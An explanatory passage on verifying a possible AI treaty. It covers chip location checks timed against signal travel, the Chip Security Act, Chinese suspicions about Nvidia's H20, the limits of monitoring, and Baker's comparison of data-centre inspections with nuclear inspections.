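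Chips that report their location could help find undeclared data centres. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. That July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. A check that only one side controls can look like espionage to the other, so a treaty would probably need hardware that both sides could examine.

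Even if states accepted monitoring hardware, it could show where chips were or what they had trained, but not what an army did with the finished model, which might run on a small computer inside a drone. Developers also keep learning to train capable models with less computing power, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the computing threshold for inspection and checking more data centres.

Baker estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. These comparisons suggest that secrecy and expense need not prevent an AI treaty. But the inspection methods need years of development, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will. Iraq's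 programme created that will for nuclear inspections, but by December 2026 no AI incident had created it for AI inspections.
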